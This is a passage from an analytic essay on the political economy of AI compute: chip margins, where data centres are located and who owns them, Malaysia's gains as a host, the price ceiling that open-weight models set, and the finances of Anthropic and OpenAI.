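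How profitable this is depends on the price of the chips. *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reports that the Ascend chip processed 33 per cent as much incoming text as an unnamed competitor and produced 42 per cent as much output. If the competitor was Nvidia's Blackwell, which DeepSeek's code also supports, the Ascend did much better than its specifications suggest, since on paper it has about a seventh of Blackwell's processing power. Running a finished model depends heavily on how fast memory can supply data, and Blackwell's memory is only twice as fast as the Ascend's.

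CFi.CN's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) adds that each Ascend chip earned 117.9 yuan an hour against 318.1 on the comparison platform, and calls this a cost advantage. Earning less per chip is a disadvantage unless the chip is correspondingly cheaper. Epoch AI guesses that this Ascend chip costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's $40,000. At those prices, an Ascend owner would earn about three quarters as much per dollar spent on chips as an Nvidia owner. A company that cannot buy Nvidia's chip could tolerate that, but few others would choose it.

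Training new models on Chinese chips has been harder. DeepSeek tried to train one on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Hugging Face, an American model-sharing platform that Nvidia has agreed to buy, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips are beginning to power training as well. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's system by 2027 or 2028. They think each company needs the other, because Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy enough compute elsewhere.

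Huawei put off selling AI chips abroad in September 2026 because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre chips to China in its forecast. American export controls protect Huawei's home market much as the Depression protected the home markets of Brazilian and Mexican producers after 1929.

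Sharma was wrong to call the industry impenetrable above its lowest stages, because Chinese companies now design and fabricate working AI chips. Sharma has been right so far about the profits. SMIC's gross margin in 2024 was 18 per cent, much closer to ASE's than to TSMC's, although SMIC and TSMC do the same kind of work. The profit goes to whoever is ahead, and a company that reaches a stage five years late finds that chips of that kind already sell cheaply. To earn that profit, China would need to overtake TSMC or find an opening like the one batteries gave its car makers. Huawei hopes to stack circuits vertically, which could deliver dense chips without the best lithography, but the first Ascend chip to use this method will not arrive until 2030.

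### Core profits outside the United States

Arrighi and Drangel's definition easily accommodates the fact that Taiwanese, Korean and Dutch companies earn so much of the surplus in an industry that American companies lead. The pattern is harder to reconcile with accounts that divide the world permanently into an exploiting North and an exploited South. In the 1960s Taiwan and South Korea were poor and supplied cheap assembly labour, and few people would have expected them to control the manufacture of the world's most valuable component.

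The invitation reading does help explain ASML's monopoly. In the late 1990s the American government let ASML join a research partnership on extreme ultraviolet light that drew on American national laboratories. It kept out the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon, because it considered Japan a competitor and the Netherlands a safe partner. That choice helped decide which country would have the monopoly.

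The United States still influences where ASML can sell its machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its best machines to China, and it restricted the next-best kind in 2023. TSMC cannot freely make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers either. The Netherlands and Taiwan thus earn core profits while Washington limits where their companies can sell, which is dependency by the usual definition. In chips, surplus and power only partly go together, contrary to what world-systems theorists usually expect.

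Foreign investors own roughly 70 per cent of TSMC's shares, so most of its dividends leave Taiwan. Taiwan still keeps a considerable amount, including taxes, the salaries of tens of thousands of engineers, and the profits TSMC puts into new factories at home. Taiwan's workers also gain from their scarce skills rather than from other workers' low wages.

Wealthy companies are the first to pay these monopoly profits. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of Nvidia's sales in the October quarter, and the largest cloud companies alone bought $60.1 billion worth. Most of these buyers are American, and almost none are in countries that supply data labour. When Microsoft overpays Nvidia, surplus moves from one American company to another. A firm in Nairobi pays towards it only if data centre owners can pass the cost on in their prices for computing power.

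## Data centres: where the computing power is and who owns it

Most of the chips that earn Nvidia its profits end up in data centres. Businesses in poorer countries usually pay for them indirectly, by renting computing power over the internet. A data centre can stand in one country, belong to a company from another and run on chips designed in a third. The income is split among all three, so a country that hosts a lot of computing power may keep little of what it earns.

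### Location, ownership and chips

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), break national control over computing power into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which nationality owns the data centres, and which nationality makes the chips. The country where a data centre is located gets the wages, electricity sales and local taxes. The data centre's owner gets the profit from renting out the machines, and the chip's designer gets the monopoly profit in its price, wherever the chip is installed.

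The method comes from *Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that covered only location. In October 2023, they listed the cloud regions of six large cloud providers, three American and three Chinese, from the providers' websites. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres near a city, and customers choose which region to rent from. For each region, the researchers recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could use.

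They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 such regions and the United States 22, but the American ones had much better chips. Eight of the nine regions with the H100, then Nvidia's best, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. About two thirds of the Chinese regions had nothing newer than the V100, which dates from 2017.

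The researchers called countries with chips suited to training AI models the "Compute North", those with chips mainly suited to running finished models the "Compute South", and those with neither "Compute Deserts". Despite their names, the groups match the division between rich and poor countries only at the bottom, where most of Africa had no cloud regions. The best chip customers could rent in Switzerland and Taiwan was the V100, the same as in Peru and Thailand, while India had the more recent A100. Norway had a cloud region with no AI chips.

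The newer census covers nine providers that together hold about 70 per cent of the market; three are European. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers counted 225 cloud regions, and the 132 with AI chips were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suited to training. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The 2023 census had found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so either the providers have withdrawn them or the researchers now count more strictly.

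Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI regions on their own territory that domestic companies run, although the census leaves out small local providers. Chip supply is even more concentrated. *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a Voronoi chart drawn from the same data, lists only the United States and China as having domestic chip suppliers, and attributes over 95 per cent of the accelerators to American chip makers. The census does not count individual chips, so this percentage probably refers to the regions that offer them.

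Counting regions is also a poor guide to the amount of compute, because cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region secret. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now runs a more detailed database, *AI compute*, which divides regions into smaller zones and sorts them by their best chip. But a zone with a few A100s from 2020 is in the same top tier as one with thousands of Nvidia's recent B300s. The United States has a fifth of the AI regions in this database, but an estimated share of nearly three quarters of the world's compute.

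### How much each country has

The most recent estimates come from Epoch AI's database of AI chip imports, updated in November 2026, which combines customs records with figures for domestic production. Customs records are useful here because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so most first cross a border there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

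People still often quote an older figure, that the United States has about three quarters of the total. It dates from May 2025, when Epoch AI added up the performance of the large chip clusters it knew about. The two figures for the United States are close, but estimates of China's share vary widely, though they all draw on Epoch AI's data.

| What the estimate counts | China's share of the world total |
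|---|---|
| Computing power owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Computing power that has reached China since 2022 | About 10% |
| Electrical power capacity of the chips | About 11.5% |
| Computing power of known clusters in May 2025 | 15% |
| Number of AI chips | About 18% |

If China has 18 per cent of the chips but 10 per cent of the computing power, its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same work, so Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share at 11.5 per cent by electrical power but about 5 per cent by performance.

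Smuggling explains much of the gap between 5 and 10 per cent. The ownership figure leaves out chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI's median estimate puts at 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google's 5 million H100 equivalents make up about a quarter of the world total, so the total is around 20 million. Chinese companies' 5 per cent is then about 1 million, and adding the smuggled chips brings their share to about 8 per cent. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's older cluster data, advised reading the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

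Europe fits the theory less well than China does. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5 per cent, although Europe has about a quarter of world output. If being in the core guaranteed computing power, Germany and France would have far more of it. Computing power is distributed much more unequally among countries than income is, and the United States has far more of it than any other core country.

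Some rankings place the United Arab Emirates second in the world, ahead of China, because they count announced data centres as if they already existed. Epoch AI's cluster database lists a planned campus in Abu Dhabi with an estimated capacity of 20 million H100 equivalents, about as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. The estimate is a rough guess based on the power the site is supposed to have in 2030. The database has a separate entry for Stargate UAE, a project on the same campus, so adding up the entries counts part of the campus twice. Epoch AI labels both as planned, and the Federal Reserve's staff charted planned clusters separately from existing ones. Europe 2031 warns that some European sites may never be built either.

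### Who owns the machines and who uses them

Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100 equivalents come from chips Google designed itself, so it pays Nvidia much less per unit of compute than the others do. Chinese companies together hold just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the largest American owners, and their share has been falling.

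American companies also own much of the compute in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that American companies operate 48 per cent of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment value. The operator's nationality also matters legally. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* notes that the American CLOUD Act can compel American providers to disclose data they control in any country, and that a Chinese intelligence law places similar duties on Chinese firms abroad.

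The companies that use the most compute often own little of it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five frontier developers in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
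| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6 million, or roughly 30 per cent of the world total. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or runs systems that choose advertisements and recommend videos. OpenAI alone probably used more compute than all Chinese companies legally owned. But Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American export controls generally permit, according to Epoch AI. Figures for ownership and location therefore both understate the compute available to Chinese developers.

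Owning data centres is profitable, but the business is easier to enter than chipmaking. In 2024 Amazon's cloud division had an operating margin of 37 per cent and Google's had 14 per cent, compared with Nvidia's 62 per cent. The cloud margins cover every kind of service, including storage and databases, which customers find hard to move. Newcomers with enough money can start renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, an American company that once mined cryptocurrency, became one of OpenAI's main suppliers within a few years, and SpaceX now rents some of its own capacity to Anthropic and Google. Competing at the top costs tens of billions of dollars, which keeps out nearly every company in a poor country but not other rich companies.

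Customers in poorer countries have so far spent little on this computing power. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87 per cent of the world's cloud computing exports. In 2023, about 84 per cent of those American exports went to high-income countries, 14 per cent to upper-middle-income ones, 2 per cent to lower-middle-income ones such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, and almost none to low-income ones.

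World exports of cloud computing are worth a little over $9 billion a year. Based on that figure, lower-middle-income countries would pay American providers about $160 million a year, roughly what 40,000 full-time data labellers earn at $2 an hour. The true amount is higher because trade statistics leave out local sales by the providers' foreign subsidiaries, but it would have to be many times higher for cloud services to transfer a significant share of poorer countries' income. In Wright's terms, the poorest countries are for now more excluded from this market than exploited in it.

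### Why cheap electricity has not attracted more data centres

Trade economics offers the best competing explanation of this geography. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, examines why countries with cheap power do not export computing. Kyrgyzstan could produce computing power more cheaply than any other country in the study, but it has 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most foreign money among developing economies, although their costs are average.

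Lokshin's model resembles Ricardo's example of wine and cloth, except that the traded good is computation. Each of 85 countries can produce compute up to its capacity, at a cost that depends on its electricity, hardware and data centre buildings. Lokshin removed energy subsidies from the cost figures because subsidies make some countries look cheaper than they are. Selling to another country adds two costs. Distance slows the response, which matters more when a chatbot is answering a user than when a developer is training a model. Buyers also count an extra cost when they distrust the country where the data centre is.

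Hardware makes up roughly 90 per cent of the cost of a unit of compute and sells at about the same price everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. Even a modest premium for distrust can therefore outweigh the saving from buying abroad. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $1.00 to supply in the cheapest country and $1.15 in Germany. If German buyers treat the risk of dealing with the cheapest country's courts and government as an extra 20 per cent, the foreign hour effectively costs them $1.20, and they buy at home. Lokshin finds that distrust among buyers in rich countries removes nearly all of developing countries' export potential.

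Expensive finance has a similar effect. The weighted average cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders together require, as a percentage of the money invested. Lokshin compares large cloud companies from rich countries with local operators in developing countries whose cost of capital is 10 percentage points higher. For a chip that costs $25,000 and runs all 8,760 hours of the year, the difference is

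$25,000 × 0.10 ÷ 8,760 ≈ $0.29 an hour.

This matches Lokshin's figure, which works out at about $25,400 of capital per chip. It is also about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers, so that difference must be about 7 cents an hour. A chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, would cost 7 cents an hour more to run if electricity cost 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour.

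The example charges interest on the chip's full price every year, which overstates the cost for an operator who pays off the chip gradually. With equal payments over four years, raising the cost of capital from 10 to 20 per cent adds about 20 cents an hour instead of 29. Other assumptions make the estimate too low. If an operator rents out its chips only 60 per cent of the time, the 29 cents becomes 48 cents per hour sold. Newer chips also cost more than $25,000, although they do more work in an hour. In all these cases, finance matters far more than electricity.

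Wage differences, which drive unequal exchange in Emmanuel's theory, have little effect on the price of compute because a data centre has few employees and very expensive machines. If there is unequal exchange in this trade, it has to come through the price of the chips, the cost of capital or the terms that owners get from host governments.

Lokshin's account of finance also explains part of the ownership pattern. The 10-point handicap applies to local operators, but Microsoft can raise money at American rates and build in Kenya. It is therefore much easier for a poor country to host a data centre than for one of its companies to own one. The American companies' advantage comes from cheap capital and does not depend on exploiting the host country.

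The model does not explain why borrowing costs more in poor countries or why buyers distrust them. Lokshin attributes both to a lack of institutional credibility, which governments can improve with measures such as enforceable rules on data and dependable power contracts. But Lokshin also includes "geopolitical alignment with buyers", which depends on the buyers' governments too. World-systems theorists would add that high interest rates are part of being in the periphery, not an independent cause of it.

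Lenders' records could help settle the question about finance. If investors earn no more in poorer countries than elsewhere after defaults and currency losses, the 10 points are a fair price for risk. If they earn more, borrowers in those countries are paying a premium to the core.

Lokshin also ranks producers on the assumption that prices only cover costs. This is reasonable for working out where data centres should go, but it leaves monopoly profit out of the analysis. Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 per cent is included in the 90 per cent of costs that Lokshin attributes to hardware. A country that could import chips at the cost of making them would produce compute far more cheaply than any country does now, whatever it paid for electricity.

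The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, reaches conclusions similar to Lokshin's. Its *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026) says data centres are concentrated where there is reliable power, good fibre connections, available land, finance and predictable regulation. But investment is growing in Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and South Africa, where power and connections are often unreliable.

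### What Malaysia gains as a host

Malaysia has quickly become a major host of data centres without owning much of the technology. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 for about three years, and developers moved across the strait to the Malaysian state of Johor, which had land and power and was close enough to serve the same customers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have each announced investments of billions of dollars in Malaysia. In October 2023, the Oxford researchers found only one Malaysian cloud region with AI chips, and it offered only V100s. TrendForce (2025) reported that Taiwan exported $2.4 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, nearly fifteen times as much as a year earlier.

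Some of this hardware did not stay in Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could account for the $3.2 billion difference, although countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. A warehouse that passes servers on to China benefits Malaysia even less than a data centre does.

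A rough budget for an imaginary data centre in Johor gives a sense of how much a host can keep. Suppose it has 100 megawatts of power, enough for about 71,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. Each chip costs $25,000, for a total of about $1.8 billion, lasts four years and rents continuously for $2 an hour.

| Item | Amount per year | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the chips | $1,250 million | The chip owner |
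| Cost of the chips, spread over four years | $450 million | Nvidia and other hardware suppliers |
| Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $88 million | The Malaysian power company |
| Wages of 200 staff at $20,000 each | $4 million | Mostly Malaysian workers |

Electricity and wages together come to about 7 per cent of the rent. Malaysia doesn't keep all of that, since it generates much of its power from imported coal. Construction adds jobs for a few years. Companies tend to publish much larger job estimates. Google estimated in 2024 that its $2 billion investment in Malaysia would support 26,500 jobs by 2030. That figure includes jobs in other industries that use Google's services, and most of those jobs would not depend on a data centre in Malaysia.

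Tax could be Malaysia's largest gain, ahead of electricity and wages. If the chip owner made a taxable profit of $400 million in Malaysia, the standard company tax rate of 24 per cent would yield $96 million, more than the electricity bill. But to win investment, Malaysia has offered data centre investors allowances that can cancel most of their income tax for up to ten years. A cloud company that leases space in someone else's building may also book the income from its chips in another country.

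Hosting data centres also uses water and causes carbon emissions, which the table leaves out. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 1,024 chips in the United Arab Emirates uses 34.3 million litres of water a year, or about 94,000 litres a day. That would supply fewer than 200 people at 500 litres each. The study calls the environmental cost extreme, which seems an exaggeration for a cluster this small, even in a very dry country. But half a million chips cooled the same way would use as much water as about 90,000 people. Emissions from electricity are higher in countries that burn coal. The study estimates that a single cluster emits almost 14,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in India, compared with about 2,000 in Kenya, where most power is renewable.

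Having a data centre nearby does not guarantee access to it. A start-up in Kuala Lumpur that rents chips in Johor gets slightly faster responses and can keep its data under Malaysian law, but it pays the same market price as a start-up in Bangkok. If a foreign developer has reserved all the chips, the start-up gets none. A government can ask for part of the capacity as a condition of planning permission or cheap power, or it can buy chips itself, as sovereign AI programmes do.

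Malaysia has some bargaining power because American and Chinese companies both want its sites. Tech Policy Press describes Malaysia's policy as hedging between the superpowers. In *Courting the “compute neutrals”*, Seer and Tseng argue that Washington should draw Southeast Asian countries away from Chinese AI, and they consider Malaysia critical because so many chips pass through it. But Malaysia's data centres need an American supplier's cooperation for every advanced chip, so the government cannot treat the two sides equally.

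### Is hosting a semi-peripheral role?

In Arrighi and Drangel's scheme only a country can be semi-peripheral, and hosting data centres by itself looks like a peripheral activity. Many countries can offer land and electricity, their costs are within 20 per cent of one another, and they compete by cutting taxes. The profit goes to the companies that own or design the machines.

But the largest host by far is the United States, and Ireland, Sweden and Japan are hosts too. The United States differs from Malaysia in that its own companies own most of the data centres on its soil. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) measures the same difference across the whole supply chain. It divides the chain into 137 possible positions and records separately where companies have their headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but the work for only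 one of them takes place in Switzerland. Companies based in Vietnam hold one position, while the country hosts the work for four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its work by itself gives a government control.

Most of Malaysia's data centres, like most of its chip assembly plants, have foreign owners. Adding hosting to assembly gives a country more activities at the less profitable stages of the supply chain, which does not by itself improve its mix of activities. Hosting could still help indirectly if local firms learned to build and run data centres and then owned them. Malaysian construction and power companies have already gained a lot of this work, but most of a data centre's cost is equipment they do not make.

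The host's position might improve once the data centre is built. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the American economist Raymond Vernon observed that a foreign mining company can demand generous terms before it invests, but that the host government gains bargaining power once the mine is built. He called this the "obsolescing bargain". A data centre's buildings and grid connection cannot be moved either, but its chips can. The chips also need replacing every few years, so the owner can regularly choose to install the next generation elsewhere.

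Host countries still seem to charge less than they could. Electricity in the Johor example costs 7 per cent of the rental income, so doubling its price would take another 7 per cent, which the owner could afford. Malaysia raised electricity prices for large data centres in 2025, and developers have continued to build there. A country that raises its prices alone risks losing data centres to neighbours that keep theirs low, because 7 per cent is a large part of the 12 to 20 per cent difference in costs between countries.

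Several hosts acting together would have a better chance, as the oil exporters did in the 1970s. Lehdonvirta, in an interview quoted by ITPro, compares compute producers' future influence to that of oil-producing countries. The Carnegie Endowment also expects host countries to shape how AI develops, and urges democracies to build more data centres. But the oil lay under the exporters' own land, and buyers had few other sources. Data centres can go almost anywhere with a large grid connection, and hosts have to import the scarce component, the chip.

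## Frontier models: prices, rival models and the developers' earnings

Few businesses in poorer countries rent chips directly. Most pay to use a finished model, by monthly subscription or by the token, and the model's developer pays for the data centre. If the AI industry overcharges the rest of the world, the developers' prices and profits are the obvious places to look. So far the largest American developers have made little or no profit, and much of what their customers pay goes to the owners of chips and data centres.

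### Why wages explain little of the price

In Emmanuel's formula, every unit of a good takes a certain number of hours to make, so a lower wage makes each unit cheaper. But most of the specialised work on an AI model happens before the first sale. Training is a fixed cost, the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Timcke puts this cost at about $5 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, and cites projections of $500 million to $1 billion for later models.

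If F is the fixed cost, Q the number of units sold and m the cost of serving one more unit, the average cost of a unit is

F/Q + m

If training costs $1 billion and processing a million tokens costs $1, a developer that sells a billion units of a million tokens has an average cost of $2.00 per unit, while one that sells four billion has an average cost of $1.25. Wages have much less effect. If data labellers' pay made up a tenth of the training bill and the developer halved it, the average cost at a billion units would fall from $2.00 to $1.95.

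Measured in hours of work, the exchange is still very unequal. An individual subscription to Claude, the model made by the American developer Anthropic, costs $20 a month. At Sama's 2025 minimum pay, a labeller in Nairobi would have to work about 14 hours to earn that, while an American on $35 an hour would need 34 minutes. The developer's costs are the same for both customers, so the difference comes entirely from their wages. Emmanuel's mechanism could explain why Kenyan wages are low, but it doesn't explain the $20 price.

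Any transfer from users to the developer itself must therefore come from monopoly rent. A price several times m does not prove that the developer earns rent, because the developer must also recover F. In the example, a developer that sells a billion units must charge $2 per unit to break even, twice the cost of serving each one.

### The most a developer can charge

A buyer who can choose another model will pay at most the price of that substitute plus whatever the better model is worth to them on top. In symbols,

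p ≤ pₛ + (v − vₛ)

where p is the price of the better model, pₛ the price of the substitute, and v and vₛ are what the two models are worth to the buyer. If an open-weight model costs $1 per million tokens and the buyer values the better model at $4 more, the ceiling is $5. At $6 the buyer would switch.

The open-weight model also protects buyers who never use it, because it limits the price of the better model. Suppose the open-weight model costs $1 and is worth $10 to a buyer, while the better one is worth $14. Even at the maximum price of $5, the buyer of the better model comes out $9 ahead, the same as with the open-weight model. If the open-weight model improves until the better one is worth only $1 more, the maximum price falls to $2. The developer then earns no rent, although its own model is as good as before.

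The most a developer can charge depends on the buyer. A law firm in London might pay $4 more for the better model than for an open-weight one, and a school in Accra 50 cents more. If there are equal numbers of each and serving either costs $1, a developer that has to set a single price earns far more by charging $5, which only the law firms will pay, than by charging everyone $1.50. The school then uses the open-weight model. Such pricing tends to exclude poorer customers from the best models, in Wright's sense, more than it exploits them.

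Developers reduce this loss of customers by selling several versions. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research company Sacra, Anthropic charges $2 per million tokens of input for Sonnet 5.5, $4 for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI has sold a cheaper subscription in India since 2025. Such price differences suggest some market power, since a seller without any would have to charge everyone the same. Here, though, they benefit poorer buyers.

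Switching costs raise the price a developer can charge firms that have designed their software around its model, but these costs seem low for now. Sacra reports that many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product.

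### Free models still need chips

Open-weight models put a lower limit on prices as well as an upper one, because someone has to pay for the chips that run them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so running one copy of the model takes at least 18 of them, which would cost about $450,000 at $25,000 each. A start-up in Nairobi can download the model for free but will almost certainly rent access to it from a company that owns the chips.

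In the Johor budget, 36 cents of each dollar of rental fees paid for hardware. If Nvidia supplied all of it at its usual gross margin, about 27 of those cents were its gross profit. A firm that moves from Claude to Kimi on rented Nvidia chips therefore stops paying whatever rent Anthropic was earning but still pays Nvidia's. If the provider uses Huawei chips, some of that money goes to a Chinese company instead, probably at a lower margin.

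Cheap models can even increase the chip owners' share. They make more uses worthwhile, which raises demand for chips, and owners can charge more while chips are scarce. Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of computing power at short notice in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company told investors this "currently costs significantly more" than power under its multi-year contracts. If the short-notice price was 50% higher, about $1.7 billion of the $5 billion was a premium for scarcity.

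### How far prices have fallen

| Model | Released | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | $30 | $60 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | $15 | $75 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | $15 | $60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | $10 | $50 |

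DeepSeek priced R1 at about one twenty-seventh of the price of o1, a model of broadly similar ability released weeks earlier. This is the clearest case of a substitute undercutting a frontier model, and DeepSeek had much less computing power than OpenAI, which developed o1. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

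The price of the best model on sale has fallen much less. Fable 5.1 costs only a third less than Claude 3 Opus did more than two years earlier, although it can do far more. The difference between the two trends is consistent with the ceiling, because prices fall quickly for work that several models can do, while customers keep paying for what the newest model does better.

The premium doesn't last long. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, whereas Wallerstein estimated that a monopoly on a leading product lasted roughly thirty years. Customers may simply be upgrading because the new version costs no more, but either way the developer has to keep paying for training to keep its position. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the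 second and third quarters of 2026, a noticeable but small amount given that revenue still grew by $5.4 billion.

A lower price per token may not lower the bill, because a model working as an agent rereads files, runs tests and corrects itself, which uses many more tokens than answering a question. A job with two million tokens of input and 100,000 of output costs $10 on Opus 5.5 before any discount for repeated text. That is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time in San Francisco, but it would have covered seven hours' wages for a Sama labeller in Nairobi.

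### Who has switched to Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives complained that American companies, large and small, were adopting Chinese open-weight models. According to the news site The Record, their report attributed this to the models' low price, ease of customisation and good results, and named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider the trend a security risk, so they had a motive to stress it, and their list does not show how much these companies use the Chinese models. But Sacra also reports that Cursor developed its Composer 2.5 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Companies that could have bought American models have evidently found the substitutes good enough for some purposes.

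Customers' payments often still stay in the United States. Fireworks, an American company, runs Kimi K3 on computers there and promises not to keep customers' data. Moonshot did the expensive training, but the payments go to Fireworks and its chip suppliers.

Evidence from poorer countries is thinner. Microsoft, which sells a rival product, estimated in early 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Much of this use is probably of DeepSeek's free chatbot, which runs on servers that DeepSeek controls, so the estimate shows demand for a free alternative to American chatbots but not that African firms are running open-weight models themselves.

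The ceiling depends on companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to train. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls this "strategic market openness" and explains it by competition for technological leadership. A company that is behind can gain users, and developers who learn its tools, by giving away the kind of model the leader sells. Foster expects the practice to last and perhaps grow, and thinks firms that adapt the models could learn enough to catch up a little. Critics call much of it "open washing" because companies publish the parameters but rarely the training data or the full method.

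Timcke warns that a country that adapts an open-weight model still depends on developers in the core. It does depend on them for future models, but much less for the one it already uses, because nobody can take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A Kenyan firm could keep using Kimi K3 even if Moonshot kept the weights of all its later models private, though its work would gradually become less competitive as other firms switched to newer models.

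### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

American law required Anthropic to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers the period to the end of September. Sacra's summary gives totals for the nine months and for the latest quarter, from which the first-quarter figures can be calculated by subtraction.

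| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | –$1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | –$0.6 billion |

Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter on computing power, for training as well as for serving customers. Rijo (2026) says in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company returned to a loss because computing power was expensive. Another cause was about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without these charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue, far below Nvidia's margin.

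The $80.7 billion net loss that Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* came mainly from notes that investors could turn into shares, and had almost nothing to do with selling models. Anthropic had raised money through these notes. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they became more valuable as the company did, and that accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. The company's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months.

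OpenAI is losing much more. Its 2025 accounts, obtained by journalists, show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of its $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that revenue was running at $50 billion a year in November, about the same as two months earlier and a fifth below what the company had hoped for. The operating loss in the last full quarter was $13.5 billion, roughly equal to three months' revenue.

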